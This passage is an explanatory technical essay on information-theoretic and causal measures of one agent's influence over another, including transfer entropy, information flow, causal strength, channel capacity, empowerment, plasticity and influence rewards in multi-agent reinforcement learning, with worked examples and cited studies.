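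They then evolved small networks of 16 binary neurons to detect motion or locate a sound, and compared the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons with the known wiring. They counted any value above zero as a detection. On average, they found 13.1 true connections and 15.2 false ones in each motion circuit, and 21.5 true and 34.4 false in each sound circuit. They missed about 30% of the true connections in the motion circuits and 19% in the sound circuits. Some of the false connections ran backwards, from effect to cause, which can happen when periodic signals line up by accident. They had noiseless recordings of every neuron and a known history length, which are better conditions than anyone studying animals or people could expect. However, the map of true connections was itself an approximation.

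### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

James and colleagues trace the problem to conditioning, which removes the information that two sources share but adds their synergy. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate these. It divides what two sources $X$ and $Y$ tell about a target $T$ into redundant information $R$, which either source gives alone, unique information $U_X$ and $U_Y$, which only one of them gives, and synergy $S$:

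$$I(X;T)=R+U_X \qquad I(Y;T)=R+U_Y$$

$$I(X,Y;T)=R+U_X+U_Y+S$$

It follows that $I(X;T\mid Y)=U_X+S$. If $T$ is the target's next step and $Y$ is the target's past, this sum is the transfer entropy, where $U_X$ is the source's unique information and $S$ is the synergy between the source and the target's past. In the push button and two switches examples, each source alone gives 0 bits about $T$, so if no part can be negative, $R$, $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are all 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

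Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. For an AND of two fair coins, each coin alone gives 0.31 bits about the result and the pair gives 0.81. One solution has no redundancy, 0.31 unique bits from each coin and 0.19 bits of synergy. Another has 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy, and every solution in between also fits. Choosing one requires a further definition of at least one of the parts, which Shannon's theory does not supply.

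In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposals and find no consensus. Much of the dispute concerns a simple system in which B raises its left hand when A tells it to and its right hand when C tells it to, and A and C decide by independent coin tosses. B's action carries 2 bits, 1 from A and 1 from C. Williams and Beer's original measure classifies 1 bit as redundant and 1 bit as synergistic, with none unique to A or C. Critics objected that A and C supply different information, even though the amounts are equal, and that independent sources should have no redundancy here, which leaves 1 bit unique to each.

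That answer seems obviously right when we describe B's posture in terms of two hands. But we could equally label B's four possible postures with four letters. This changes none of the probabilities, but the description no longer has separate parts belonging to A and C. Some researchers therefore reject the critics' requirement, and others give up the principle that labels should not matter.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no formula for the decomposition can keep three familiar properties of Shannon's information at once: no part is negative, relabelling outcomes changes nothing, and the information about a pair of outcomes equals the information about one plus the information about the other given the first. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with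 four. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that two systems with three sources each can have identical parts but different total information.

James and colleagues suggest that unique information might measure flow, if it could be measured properly. Researchers have also applied a related quantity from cryptography, intrinsic information, to simulated flocks. Unique information would handle the push-button case but not common causes. In the shared signal case, B's past provides no information about its next action, so the redundancy is 0 and all 0.531 bits are unique to A. If the observer adds the signal as a source, the 0.531 bits become entirely redundant between A and the signal, as they do in the relay case. Any decomposition that uses only the joint probabilities must treat the two cases alike.

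### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani compare their approach to pouring dye into a river. To find out where the water goes, one adds something that was not there before and looks for it downstream. For agents, the dye is an action that someone sets from outside. Judea Pearl's notation $p(b\mid do(a))$ stands for the probability that B plays $b$ when an intervention makes A play $a$, whatever A's policy would have chosen. Ay and Polani's information flow is

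$$I(A\to B)=\sum_a p(a)\sum_b p(b\mid do(a))\,\log_2\frac{p(b\mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(b\mid do(a'))}$$

This is the formula for mutual information with interventional probabilities in place of observed ones. $p(a)$ is still how often A normally takes action $a$.

In the command case, setting A's action to 1 makes B play 1 with probability 0.9, and setting it to 0 makes B play 1 with probability 0.1. A normally plays each action half the time, so the denominator is 0.5 for both of B's actions. For each of A's actions, B's resulting distribution diverges from its normal one by 0.531 bits, so the flow, which is the average, is also 0.531 bits. In the shared signal case, B plays 1 with probability 0.5 however A's action is set. The fraction is therefore always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flow is 0. In the unused command case, forcing A to play 0 would change B's behaviour, but $p(0)=0$,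 so that action has no weight in the sum. Only $a=1$ remains, so the numerator equals the denominator and the flow is again 0.

| Case | Transfer entropy, A to B | The same, given the signal | Information flow, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0.531 bits | no signal | 0.531 bits |
| Shared signal | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0.531 bits |
| Unused command | 0 | no signal | 0 |
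| Shared list | 1 bit | no signal | 0 |

Intervention removes the common-cause error, but Ay and Polani's measure still misses influence that an agent never uses. They describe it as measuring the "visible" contribution of a causal effect. It also distinguishes drivers at the bridge who respond to each other from drivers who each merely alternate. The flow from one driver's last move to the other's next move is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second.

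The full definition allows the analyst to hold other variables $S$ fixed by intervention at the same time, which isolates the routes from A to B that bypass them:

$$I(A\to B\mid do(S))=\sum_s p(s)\sum_a p(a\mid do(s))\sum_b p(b\mid do(a,s))\log_2\frac{p(b\mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid do(s))\,p(b\mid do(a',s))}$$

In one of Ay and Polani's examples, recast here with people, two officers always pass on the same order from headquarters and a soldier always carries it out. The soldier may obey the first officer and ignore the second, or may obey only when the officers agree and toss a coin if they ever differ. Since they never differ, we can't tell from any record which is true. If we intervene to fix the second officer's order, the information flow from the first officer to the soldier is 1 bit in the first case and 0.31 bits in the second.

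The answer depends on what the analyst holds fixed. If the analyst imposes the order from headquarters instead, the first officer can only repeat it, and the flow is 0 in either case. The same happens in relay if the analyst imposes the signal. Janzing and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because an agent that copies its instructions faithfully can still be essential for passing them on.

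### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the connection between agents and leave the agents' own actions alone. They picture each causal arrow as a wire. To measure the arrow from A to B, one cuts the wire and feeds B's end with random actions that have the same frequencies as A's but no connection to anything else. The causal strength is the KL divergence between the original behaviour of the whole system and its behaviour after the cut. If $Z$ stands for B's other direct causes,

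$$C_{A\to B}=\sum_{a,b,z}p(a,b,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(b\mid a',z)}$$

They illustrate the cut with a vaccine that works less well in old people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes, and seeing how much the pattern of infections changes.

Causal strength agrees with information flow in every row of the table. In relay, A is B's only direct cause, so cutting the wire gives a causal strength of the full 0.531 bits, and we don't need to decide what to do about the signal. The two measures can still differ. For the soldier who needs both officers to agree, the first officer's arrow has a causal strength of 0.42 bits, but the information flow is 0.31 bits. This is because causal strength averages over the situations that actually occur, in which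 the officers agree, while information flow also averages over the disagreements that the intervention creates.

Janzing and colleagues proved that causal strength is never less than the conditional mutual information between A and B given B's other causes, and that the two are equal if those causes are independent of A. The gap can be large when two agents keep copying each other's last action. If each makes a mistake one time in ten, the transfer entropy from one to the other is 0.21 bits and the causal strength is 0.53 bits. If each makes a mistake one time in a hundred, transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits while causal strength rises to 0.92 bits.

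These figures can be calculated without an experiment if one already knows which variables directly affect which and has recorded all the common causes. Janzing and colleagues assume both. An analyst who did not know about the signal in the shared-signal case, and who drew an arrow from A to B, would calculate a causal strength of 0.531 bits. The formula includes an intervention, but the analyst would be applying it to the wrong causal graph. Liang's alternative compares how fast the target's entropy changes with how fast it would change if the source were frozen. Liang proves that the difference is zero whenever the target's law of motion doesn't involve the source. This method also requires prior knowledge of the system, because its derivation starts from the equations that govern both source and target, which are seldom available for agents.

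### Does intervention cure the synergy problem?

James and colleagues conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure has the same flaw as transfer entropy, because it too treats relations among three or more variables as relations between pairs. This conjecture can be tested on the examples James and colleagues give.

In two switches, if one sets the upstairs switch $X$ and lets a coin decide $Y$, the light is on half the time whichever way $X$ is set. The flow from $X$ to $Z$ is therefore 0, and so is the flow from $Y$. If one holds the other switch fixed while setting each, both flows become 1 bit. Setting the two switches together also gives 1 bit. These values match the transfer entropies with and without conditioning, and again the separate values do not add up to the joint one. In push button, the flow from the button to the lamp is 0 if one leaves the lamp's earlier state alone and 1 bit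 if one fixes it. Causal strengths also fail to add up, since each of the two switches' arrows has a strength of 1 bit and both arrows together have a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues report the same result for two inputs that always agree.

So the conjecture holds for these examples. Intervention, unlike conditioning, shows whether there is an effect, but it does not divide a joint effect between the agents that produce it, and probably no method should. Someone upstairs who can see the downstairs switch can turn the light on or off at will, while someone who cannot see it has no control over the light. Zero and one are therefore both correct, for people with different knowledge, and it would be a mistake to label a single arrow with either value and call it the influence of $X$ on $Z$.

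*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) keeps the joint part separate and applies the decomposition directly to interventions. It decomposes the largest change in the expected outcome that setting a variable could produce, so the results are differences in probability rather than bits. When two switches are set by fair coins, setting one changes nothing and setting both moves the probability of light from 0 to 1, so the causal power is entirely synergistic. If each switch is up 90% of the time, flipping one shifts the probability by 0.8, because the other is usually up. Jansma's method then classifies 0.8 of the causal power as redundant and only 0.2 as synergistic, although the wiring is the same and only the predictability of the other agent has changed.

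Definitions are disputed here too. Jansma defines the redundant power of two variables as the smaller of their separate effects, and acknowledges that other definitions are possible. Like Williams and Beer's measure, this definition compares sizes, and two agents can have different effects of the same size.

### The case for transfer entropy

James and colleagues object to the word "transfer" in transfer entropy, not to its use as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. Lizier and Prokopenko defend the word, provided the analyst has first established which agents can affect which.

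The evidence comes from a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update by the same rule based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule used, known as rule 54, most of the row settles into a background that repeats every four steps. Small disturbances called gliders travel across this background, and researchers have long regarded them as the carriers of information in such systems. Information flow from each cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.523 bits. It was about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because the same rule applies everywhere, so changing a cell would change its neighbour in either place. Transfer entropy, calculated with a history of 16 steps, averaged only 0.080 bits. It was close to zero in the background, where each cell's own past already predicts its future, and high where a glider was passing.

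Both results are useful. An employee who carries out the same order every morning is under the manager's influence each day, but the order gives new information only on the day it changes. Transfer entropy identifies those days, but it does so reliably only for real causes. When Lizier and Prokopenko measured it from a cell two places away, too far for any effect to arrive in one step, they still got a pattern much like the one for the immediate neighbour. Information flow was correctly zero at that distance, but they had to use their knowledge of the automaton's rule to calculate it, because the automaton never produced some of the combinations that the formula requires.

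For people who can neither intervene nor look up the rule, Lizier and Prokopenko suggest approximating the information flow by conditioning on all the target's other direct causes and on just enough of its history to include the past states that directly affect it. In the automaton this gave 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. With 16 steps of history the same measure gave 0.193 bits, so a short history is better for finding effects and a long one for studying prediction. The approximation fails if the combinations of causes that would reveal an effect never occur. For example, a short circuit may start a fire only when something flammable is nearby. Someone who has never seen the two together, without another possible cause of fire present, will find no connection between short circuits and fires.

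## Influence an agent has and influence it uses

In the unused command example, mutual information, transfer entropy and information flow from A to B are all 0, because A always plays 1. Yet A could change B's behaviour on the next step by playing 0. A measure of potential influence has to depend on how B would respond to A's possible actions, not on what A usually does.

### Channel capacity

Shannon's theory already has such a quantity, because an engineer who builds a telegraph line wants to know how much it could carry, whatever messages people happen to send. Let A's action be the signal that goes in and B's next action the signal that comes out. B's policy then plays the part of the line. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any policy of A's could produce:

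$$C(A\to B)=\max_{p(a)} I(A_t;B_{t+1})$$

The maximum runs over all the ways A could divide its choices among its actions, while B's responses stay fixed. When B copies with probability 0.9, A's best policy is to choose its two actions with equal probability, and the capacity is 0.531 bits. The capacity is the same in command and unused command because B's policy is the same in both. If A plays one of its actions on only 10% of steps, it realizes 0.211 bits, about two-fifths of the capacity.

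Unlike mutual information, capacity is not symmetric. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment* (2005) that capacity assumes complete control over the input, which makes it a causal quantity. Calculating it therefore requires $p(b\mid do(a))$, the distribution of B's responses if someone set A's action. In the shared signal case, the capacity is 0 because B ignores A.

When there are many actions, or when B responds to some more reliably than to others, the best policy is seldom obvious. The usual way to find it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. For each action, it computes the KL divergence of B's resulting behaviour from B's average behaviour, then multiplies the action's probability by 2 to the power of that divergence. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and repeats. If A starts by playing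 1 on 10% of steps, the first round raises this to 27% and the second to 41%, and later rounds approach 50%. At the end, every action that A still uses has the same divergence, which is the capacity.

### Dahl's measure and unexercised power

Political theorists have long argued about a similar distinction. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* restates this in terms of two conditional probabilities, and the amount of power is the difference between them:

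$$M=P(B\text{ does }x\mid A\text{ does }w)-P(B\text{ does }x\mid A\text{ does not do }w)$$

In command, A playing 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that B plays 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so $M$ is 0.8. If B did the opposite of A nine times in ten, $M$ would be −0.8, but mutual information would not change. The formula doesn't include how often A does $w$, so $M$ is also 0.8 in unused command. Calculating it there requires knowing how B would respond to a 0, which is not in the record. In shared signal, the observed probabilities also give 0.8, so Dahl's measure, like capacity, needs an intervention.

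| Case | Realized influence (information flow) | Dahl's measure, setting A's action | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0.531 bits | 0.8 | 0.531 bits |
| Command, A plays 1 on 10% of steps | 0.211 bits | 0.8 | 0.531 bits |
| Unused command | 0 | 0.8 | 0.531 bits |
| Shared signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dahl's measure and capacity are both zero exactly when A has no power over B, but they scale differently. If A could only raise the probability that B plays 1 from 45% to 55%, $M$ would be 0.1, an eighth of its value in command, while the capacity would be 0.007 bits, about a seventieth of its value in command. Capacity also depends on the starting probability. Raising the probability from 0 to 10% also makes $M$ 0.1, but the capacity is 0.055 bits, because B would otherwise never play 1, so an observer who sees B play 1 can be certain of what A did.

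Later theorists, including Steven Lukes and Peter Morriss, objected to equating power with its exercise. Power is an ability, and people keep their abilities when they aren't using them. Parietti, in *On the Concept of Power*, calls power "the modal concept of politics", meaning that it concerns what could happen. The objection is stronger against inferring power from who prevailed in past decisions than against Dahl's formula, which compares what B would do in two situations whether or not both have occurred.

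Realized influence in bits also differs from exercised power. Suppose that A, in the unused command example, plays 1 at every step in order to keep B at 1. A is then always exercising its power, which makes B play 1 on 90% of steps instead of 10%. Realized influence is still 0 because A's behaviour never varies. A zero may therefore mean that A leaves its power unused or that A always uses it in the same way.

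### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed capacity as a general-purpose goal for animals and machines. Designers normally write a separate utility function for each task. But a bacterium that seeks sugar, a chimpanzee that seeks status and a person who seeks money all gain options, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. Counting the available actions would be too crude, since several may lead to the same result. Klyubin and colleagues instead defined empowerment as the capacity from an agent's next $n$ actions to what its sensor reads afterwards:

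$$\mathcal{E}^n=\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1}\,;S_{t+n})$$

$S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last of those actions. Empowerment is 0 if every action leads to the same reading, or if the reading is random regardless of what the agent does.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment covers both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control, so it is not yet a measure of influence over another agent. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Similarly, if A gives orders to B but never learns what B did, A's empowerment is 0, although the capacity from A to B is 0.531 bits. If A sees B's action correctly nine times in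 ten, A's empowerment is 0.32 bits. The two figures are equal only when A sees B's actions perfectly and sees nothing else that it can affect.

An agent's influence also depends on what it knows, as it did for the person at one of the two light switches. Klyubin and colleagues call this knowledge the agent's context.

The original definition of empowerment has the agent fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. Abel and colleagues adopt a later version by Philippe Capdepuy, in which the agent may respond to what it observes along the way. Because the agent can respond, this version uses directed information instead of mutual information. With mutual information, A could gain 9 bits of empowerment over ten steps merely by copying the coin tosses of a B that ignored it.

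Readers have to check which quantity a paper means by "empowerment". Abel and colleagues define it as a maximum over a set of agents, but they also apply the word to a set of one, where it equals the directed information that the agent actually realizes. In unused command, A's empowerment over B's actions is 0.531 bits per step in the usual sense and 0 in the single-agent sense. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, likewise plot the "empowerment" of individual policies, meaning the directed information from each policy's actions to the states that follow.

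### Transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the capacity from one agent's actions to something about another agent. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) used the other agent's future sensor reading. They wanted computer-controlled opponents that would behave sensibly in a dungeon game even after a designer changed the levels or the rules. At each turn, their opponent looks three steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of three capacities: its own empowerment (weight 0.5), the player's empowerment (−0.5), and the transfer empowerment from opponent to player (0.1). The last term keeps the opponent close to the player. Even when the opponent cannot yet reduce the player's options, it tends to stay where it can affect what the player perceives, and from there it may be able to do more later.

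Affecting what B perceives is not the same as affecting what B does. If A can switch a light in B's room on and off, the capacity from A's action to B's sensor is 1 bit, even if B pays no attention to the light. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, therefore used the capacity to the other agent's next action:

$$\mathcal{E}^{A\to B}(s)=\max_{\omega} I(A_t;B_{t+1}\mid s)$$

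Here $s$ is the current state and $\omega$ is a hypothetical policy that A doesn't have to follow. If A can affect B's decisions only through B's senses, the capacity from A to B's action can't exceed the capacity from A to what B senses.

Agents that train together often learn to expect their partner's usual behaviour instead of reacting to what the partner does, and they fail when the partner changes. To correct this, Van der Heiden and colleagues added a training reward for transfer empowerment, which favours agents that would react. A neural network is trained to predict A's action from B's response, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Training then shifts $\omega$ towards actions with distinguishable effects, and B's real policy towards responding to them.

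In each test task, a speaker knew which landmark was the target and a listener had to move to it. The simple task had three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so one symbol per landmark was enough. The challenging task had six unmarked landmarks and five symbols, so it was better for the speaker to steer the listener step by step. The hard task added six obstacles, and the listener could not see the landmarks. Van der Heiden and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that added a reward for either realized mutual information between actions or transfer empowerment. Lower figures are better.

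| Extra reward | Simple: distance to target | Challenging: distance | Hard: distance | Hard: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Realized influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment more than halved collisions in the hard task but nearly doubled the distance in the simple one. Rewarding realized influence gave the worst distances throughout, and its low collision rate may only mean that the listener stayed away from the area with the obstacles. Van der Heiden and colleagues explain the difference by the entropy limit on realized mutual information, which means that rewarding it encourages agents to keep varying their behaviour even after they have found the right thing to do. A reward for capacity avoids this problem, because a speaker that always sends the same symbol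 still scores well if the listener would react to a different one. The comparison is limited, however, because the realized-influence agents learned separately while the others used a centralized training method, and because the learning curves average only three training runs.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment that held the speaker's symbol fixed for ten steps and tracked where the listener went. After training with transfer empowerment, the speaker had nearly perfect control over the listener. One symbol made it stop, and each of the others sent it in a different direction. Listeners from ordinary training separated the directions less well and never used the wait action. But van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that transfer empowerment doesn't measure whether the listener's reaction is good. A listener that reliably walked into obstacles on command would score just as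 highly, so the task reward has to rule that out.

### Plasticity

Any influence of A on B is also B's susceptibility to A, which Abel and colleagues call B's plasticity. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. So if two agents observe only each other's actions, A's empowerment equals B's plasticity. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, which raises both her empowerment and how much Bob's play can depend on hers.

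The proof is short because the two names refer to the same flow of information, viewed from opposite ends. It follows that a high score for A may be due to A's many options or to B's readiness to respond, and that training either agent can change the score. Van der Heiden and colleagues increased the speaker's potential influence largely by changing the listener.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and its plasticity limit each other over the same windows of time. By the conservation law, the flows in the two directions add up to a mutual information, which can't be larger than the entropy of either agent's actions. If each agent has two actions and both windows cover the same ten steps, the two flows total at most 10 bits. Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing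 and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse gets the most new information. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most control but learns nothing it didn't cause.

Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximize both quantities at once, and suggest that designers should balance them. Their theorem limits empowerment in the single-agent sense, meaning the flows that one fixed pair realizes, but it doesn't limit potential influence. Suppose A and B would each copy the other faithfully. If A switched to tossing coins, it could pass about 10 bits to B in ten steps, and if B switched instead, it could pass as many to A. Both agents have this ability throughout, though they can't both use it at the same time. An agent can also be influential in one period and receptive in another, since the limit applies only to matching time windows.

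Every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. If a fixed rule determines A's actions from what has happened so far, B's past already implies everything B will see, so observing A adds no information. B's plasticity is therefore zero even if B responds to everything A does. Abel and colleagues defend this by arguing that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise. They add that measuring the effect on an agent's memory or beliefs could avoid the result, because an agent that forgets may find a deterministic environment unpredictable.

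Their defence doesn't fully cover sets of environments, for which plasticity is the largest value in any single environment. Suppose one A in the set always plays 0, the other always plays 1, and B copies whichever it meets. B behaves differently in the two environments, but the directed information within each is 0, so the plasticity for the set is also 0. Plasticity reflects B's responsiveness only if the set includes an A that randomizes between the two actions. Channel capacity avoids the problem because its maximum is always taken over such mixtures too.

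Lucas and Precup worked out how to make an agent seek plasticity. They wrote a Bellman equation, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate gain plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(a'\mid s,a,s')}{q(a'\mid s,a)}+\gamma V(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the last state and action, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next ones, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The denominator $q$ is the probability of the next action for someone who has not seen the new state, so the immediate gain is the information the new state gives about the agent's next action. Lucas and Precup proved that repeated updating converges to a unique solution and that at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

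In the smallest example, with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no realized empowerment. The agent was deterministic, so its observations fully explained its actions, and the actions carried no information of their own. The policy with the greatest realized influence on the same environment had to randomize, choosing the two actions with equal probability in one state and with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 in the other. In a larger example, the agent could enter an orderly room or one where every move led to a random place. It went to the random room because the noise there gave it more to respond to, even though the noise was useless.

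The equation doesn't exactly match the definition by Abel and colleagues, because it considers only the latest state and action instead of the full history. Lucas and Precup found that policies with equal value could differ in total plasticity.

### The largest effect on another agent's reward

An agent may affect another without changing what it does. A thief who empties someone's savings account has a large effect on the owner, even if the owner doesn't notice for a year. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of effect in units of reward. Let $Q^B(s,\bar a,a)$ be the reward above the long-run average that B can expect from now on if A does $a$ in state $s$ while the others do $\bar a$, and everyone then follows their usual policies. A's impact on B at that moment is

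$$U^{A\to B}(s,\bar a)=\max_{a} Q^B(s,\bar a,a)-\min_{a} Q^B(s,\bar a,a)$$

This is the gap between the best and the worst that A could do to B with one move. Its average over the situations that arise is the total impact measurement. Pieroth and colleagues also average the gap within a single state, because an agent may have a large effect in one state and almost none elsewhere. If A can lower B's score by 2 points in one situation out of twenty and has no effect on B in the rest, the total impact is only 0.1.

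The measure therefore mixes potential and realized influence. For the current move, it covers everything A could do, however rarely A does it. But both the situations and everything that happens after the move come from the agents' present policies. The measure would therefore mostly miss great harm that A could do only by steadily pursuing an unusual plan over many steps.

Impact can be zero when capacity is positive. In command, if B earns the same whatever the two agents do, A's impact on B is 0 although the capacity is 0.531 bits. Impact also doesn't distinguish an agent that can only help from one that can only harm, because it measures the size of the gap but not which end the agent's usual behaviour is near.

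Pieroth and colleagues tested the measure in a game where three agents collect coins on a grid. Each agent has its own coins, and collecting any coin earns 1 point. Agents 2 and 3 lose 2 points whenever agent 1 takes one of their coins, and agent 3 also loses 2 when agent 2 takes one of its coins. The method was not given these rules, but its estimates showed that agent 1 had a large impact on all three agents, agent 2 on itself and agent 3 but little on agent 1, and agent 3 mainly on itself. The method works by learning to predict the rewards that follow each action, so it requires observing other agents' actions but not controlling them. It also requires every agent to try every action at least sometimes. The error in the total impact is at most twice the largest error in the predicted rewards. When one agent has no effect on another, errors tend to inflate the estimate, because random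 mistakes alone create a gap between the highest and lowest predictions.

### What capacity leaves out

Capacity is calculated on the assumption that B would keep responding in the same way whatever A did. This is often false over more than a few steps. For example, clients follow a financial adviser because the advice is usually sound. The policy that achieves the capacity might have the adviser say "buy" and "sell" at random, and the clients would soon stop listening. The adviser's capacity, based on how clients respond today, is therefore the influence available until they notice a change. If B is a machine with a fixed policy, the assumption holds indefinitely.

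Another problem is that the maximum includes actions the agent would never choose to take. If a commander would order a retreat on at most one day in a hundred, whatever the circumstances, the greatest influence the commander could realize is 0.025 bits a day, not 0.531. An analyst can account for such limits by taking the maximum over a restricted set of policies. Abel and colleagues do this for limits on an agent's body, memory or computing power. Limits of character are harder to establish, since the evidence for them is mostly that the agent has not yet done the thing. It makes sense to exclude orders the commander would refuse to give when predicting what the commander will do, but to include them when asking what would happen if someone else took over the post.

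An agent may also lack the knowledge to use its influence. Anyone standing in front of a safe with 1,000 possible combinations is physically able to open it or leave it shut, so the capacity is 1 bit. Someone who picks a combination at random uses only 0.011 bits. The capacity is a full bit because it is calculated for the best policy, and finding that policy requires knowing the correct combination.

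Like mutual information, capacity does not measure how much an agent's effects matter. The capacity is 3 bits if eight different signals from A make B give eight different greetings, but 1 bit if A can only make B stay in its job or resign. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence for empowerment. An animal that lived in the dark and could produce a flash visible to its own eyes would gain empowerment from doing so, whether or not the flash was useful.

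Finally, capacity can be zero when A's power is greatest. Suppose an employee obeys every rule because the manager could dismiss them, and nothing the manager did today would change the employee's next action. The capacity between them is then 0. The manager's power comes from the employee's expectation of being dismissed for disobeying. To measure it, an analyst would have to remove the manager's ability to dismiss people and see whether the employee still obeyed.

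## Rewarding agents for changing what others do

A designer can also build a measure of influence into the reward that agents learn from, so that they learn to have influence. Van der Heiden and colleagues did this with potential influence. The best-known version rewards realized influence. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (preprint 2018, ICML 2019), Jaques and colleagues gave an agent extra reward whenever its action changed what another agent was likely to do. They expected such agents to learn to coordinate, even without seeing each other's rewards.

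### How the reward works

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Here A's reward at each step is a weighted sum,

$$r_t=\alpha\,e_t+\beta\,c_t$$

where $e_t$ is what A earns from the environment, $c_t$ is the influence reward, and the designer sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The influence reward takes four steps to calculate, illustrated here with the command case, in which B copies A's last action with probability 0.9.

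1. Take the action A actually chose and find B's probabilities for its response. If A played 1, B will play 1 with probability 0.9.
2. Substitute A's other possible actions, leaving everything else that B sees and remembers unchanged. If A had played 0, B would play 1 with probability 0.1.
3. Average B's probabilities over all of A's possible actions, weighting each action by how likely A was to take it. If A tosses a fair coin, the average is 0.5.
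4. Give A the KL divergence of B's actual probabilities from the average ones, which is 0.531 bits.

In a larger group, A earns the sum of these divergences over the agents it might influence. For a single B, the formula is

$$c_t=D\Big(p(b\mid a_t,z)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a}p(\tilde a\mid z)\,p(b\mid\tilde a,z)\Big)$$

where $a_t$ is A's actual action, $\tilde a$ runs over its possible actions, and $z$ is the situation that stays fixed. Jaques and colleagues describe the average as B's policy if it did not consider A. More exactly, it is B's behaviour as it looks to someone who doesn't know what A did. A B that really ignored A might behave quite differently.

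Mutual information is an average of such divergences, so it is also the average value of this reward. To see why, write $p(b\mid z)$ for B's averaged policy. If A takes each action with probability $p(a\mid z)$, its expected reward is

$$\sum_a p(a\mid z)\sum_b p(b\mid a,z)\log_2\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{p(b\mid z)}=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b\mid z)\log_2\frac{p(a,b\mid z)}{p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid z)}=I(A;B\mid z)$$

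The first equality follows from multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(a\mid z)$. The result depends on using the same probabilities $p(a\mid z)$ to choose A's real actions and to weight the alternatives, as the proof in the paper's supplement does.

That choice makes the reward measure realized influence. In unused command, where A always plays 1, only the action A took has any weight, so A earns 0. If the designer gave both actions equal weight instead, A would earn 0.531 bits at every step, even though it never varies its action. In general, weighting the alternatives differently makes the reward equal to the mutual information plus the divergence of B's usual behaviour from its behaviour under the designer's weights.

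### Two social dilemmas

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two sequential social dilemmas, a kind of game that *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Cooperation in these games is a pattern of behaviour over many steps, rather than a single choice as in classic models such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent can gain in the short term by behaving selfishly, but all of them do better if all cooperate.

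Both games take place on a grid where agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In **Cleanup**, apples stop growing when a river fills with waste. Somebody has to clean the river, but cleaning earns no points and the cleaner can't collect apples at the same time. In **Harvest**, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped bare never recovers, so agents have to leave some uneaten. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam. It loses 1 point for firing, and any agent the beam hits loses 50. Each agent sees only part of the map.

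### Influence through actions

In the first experiment, some of the five agents were influencers, which earned the influence reward. Influencers acted first at each step, and the others could respond immediately. The training program read B's probabilities directly from B's neural network. Jaques and colleagues compared these groups with agents trained by a standard algorithm, A3C, and with agents that could see each other's actions but earned nothing for influence. For each type, they searched for the best training settings and ran those settings from five random starting points, called seeds.

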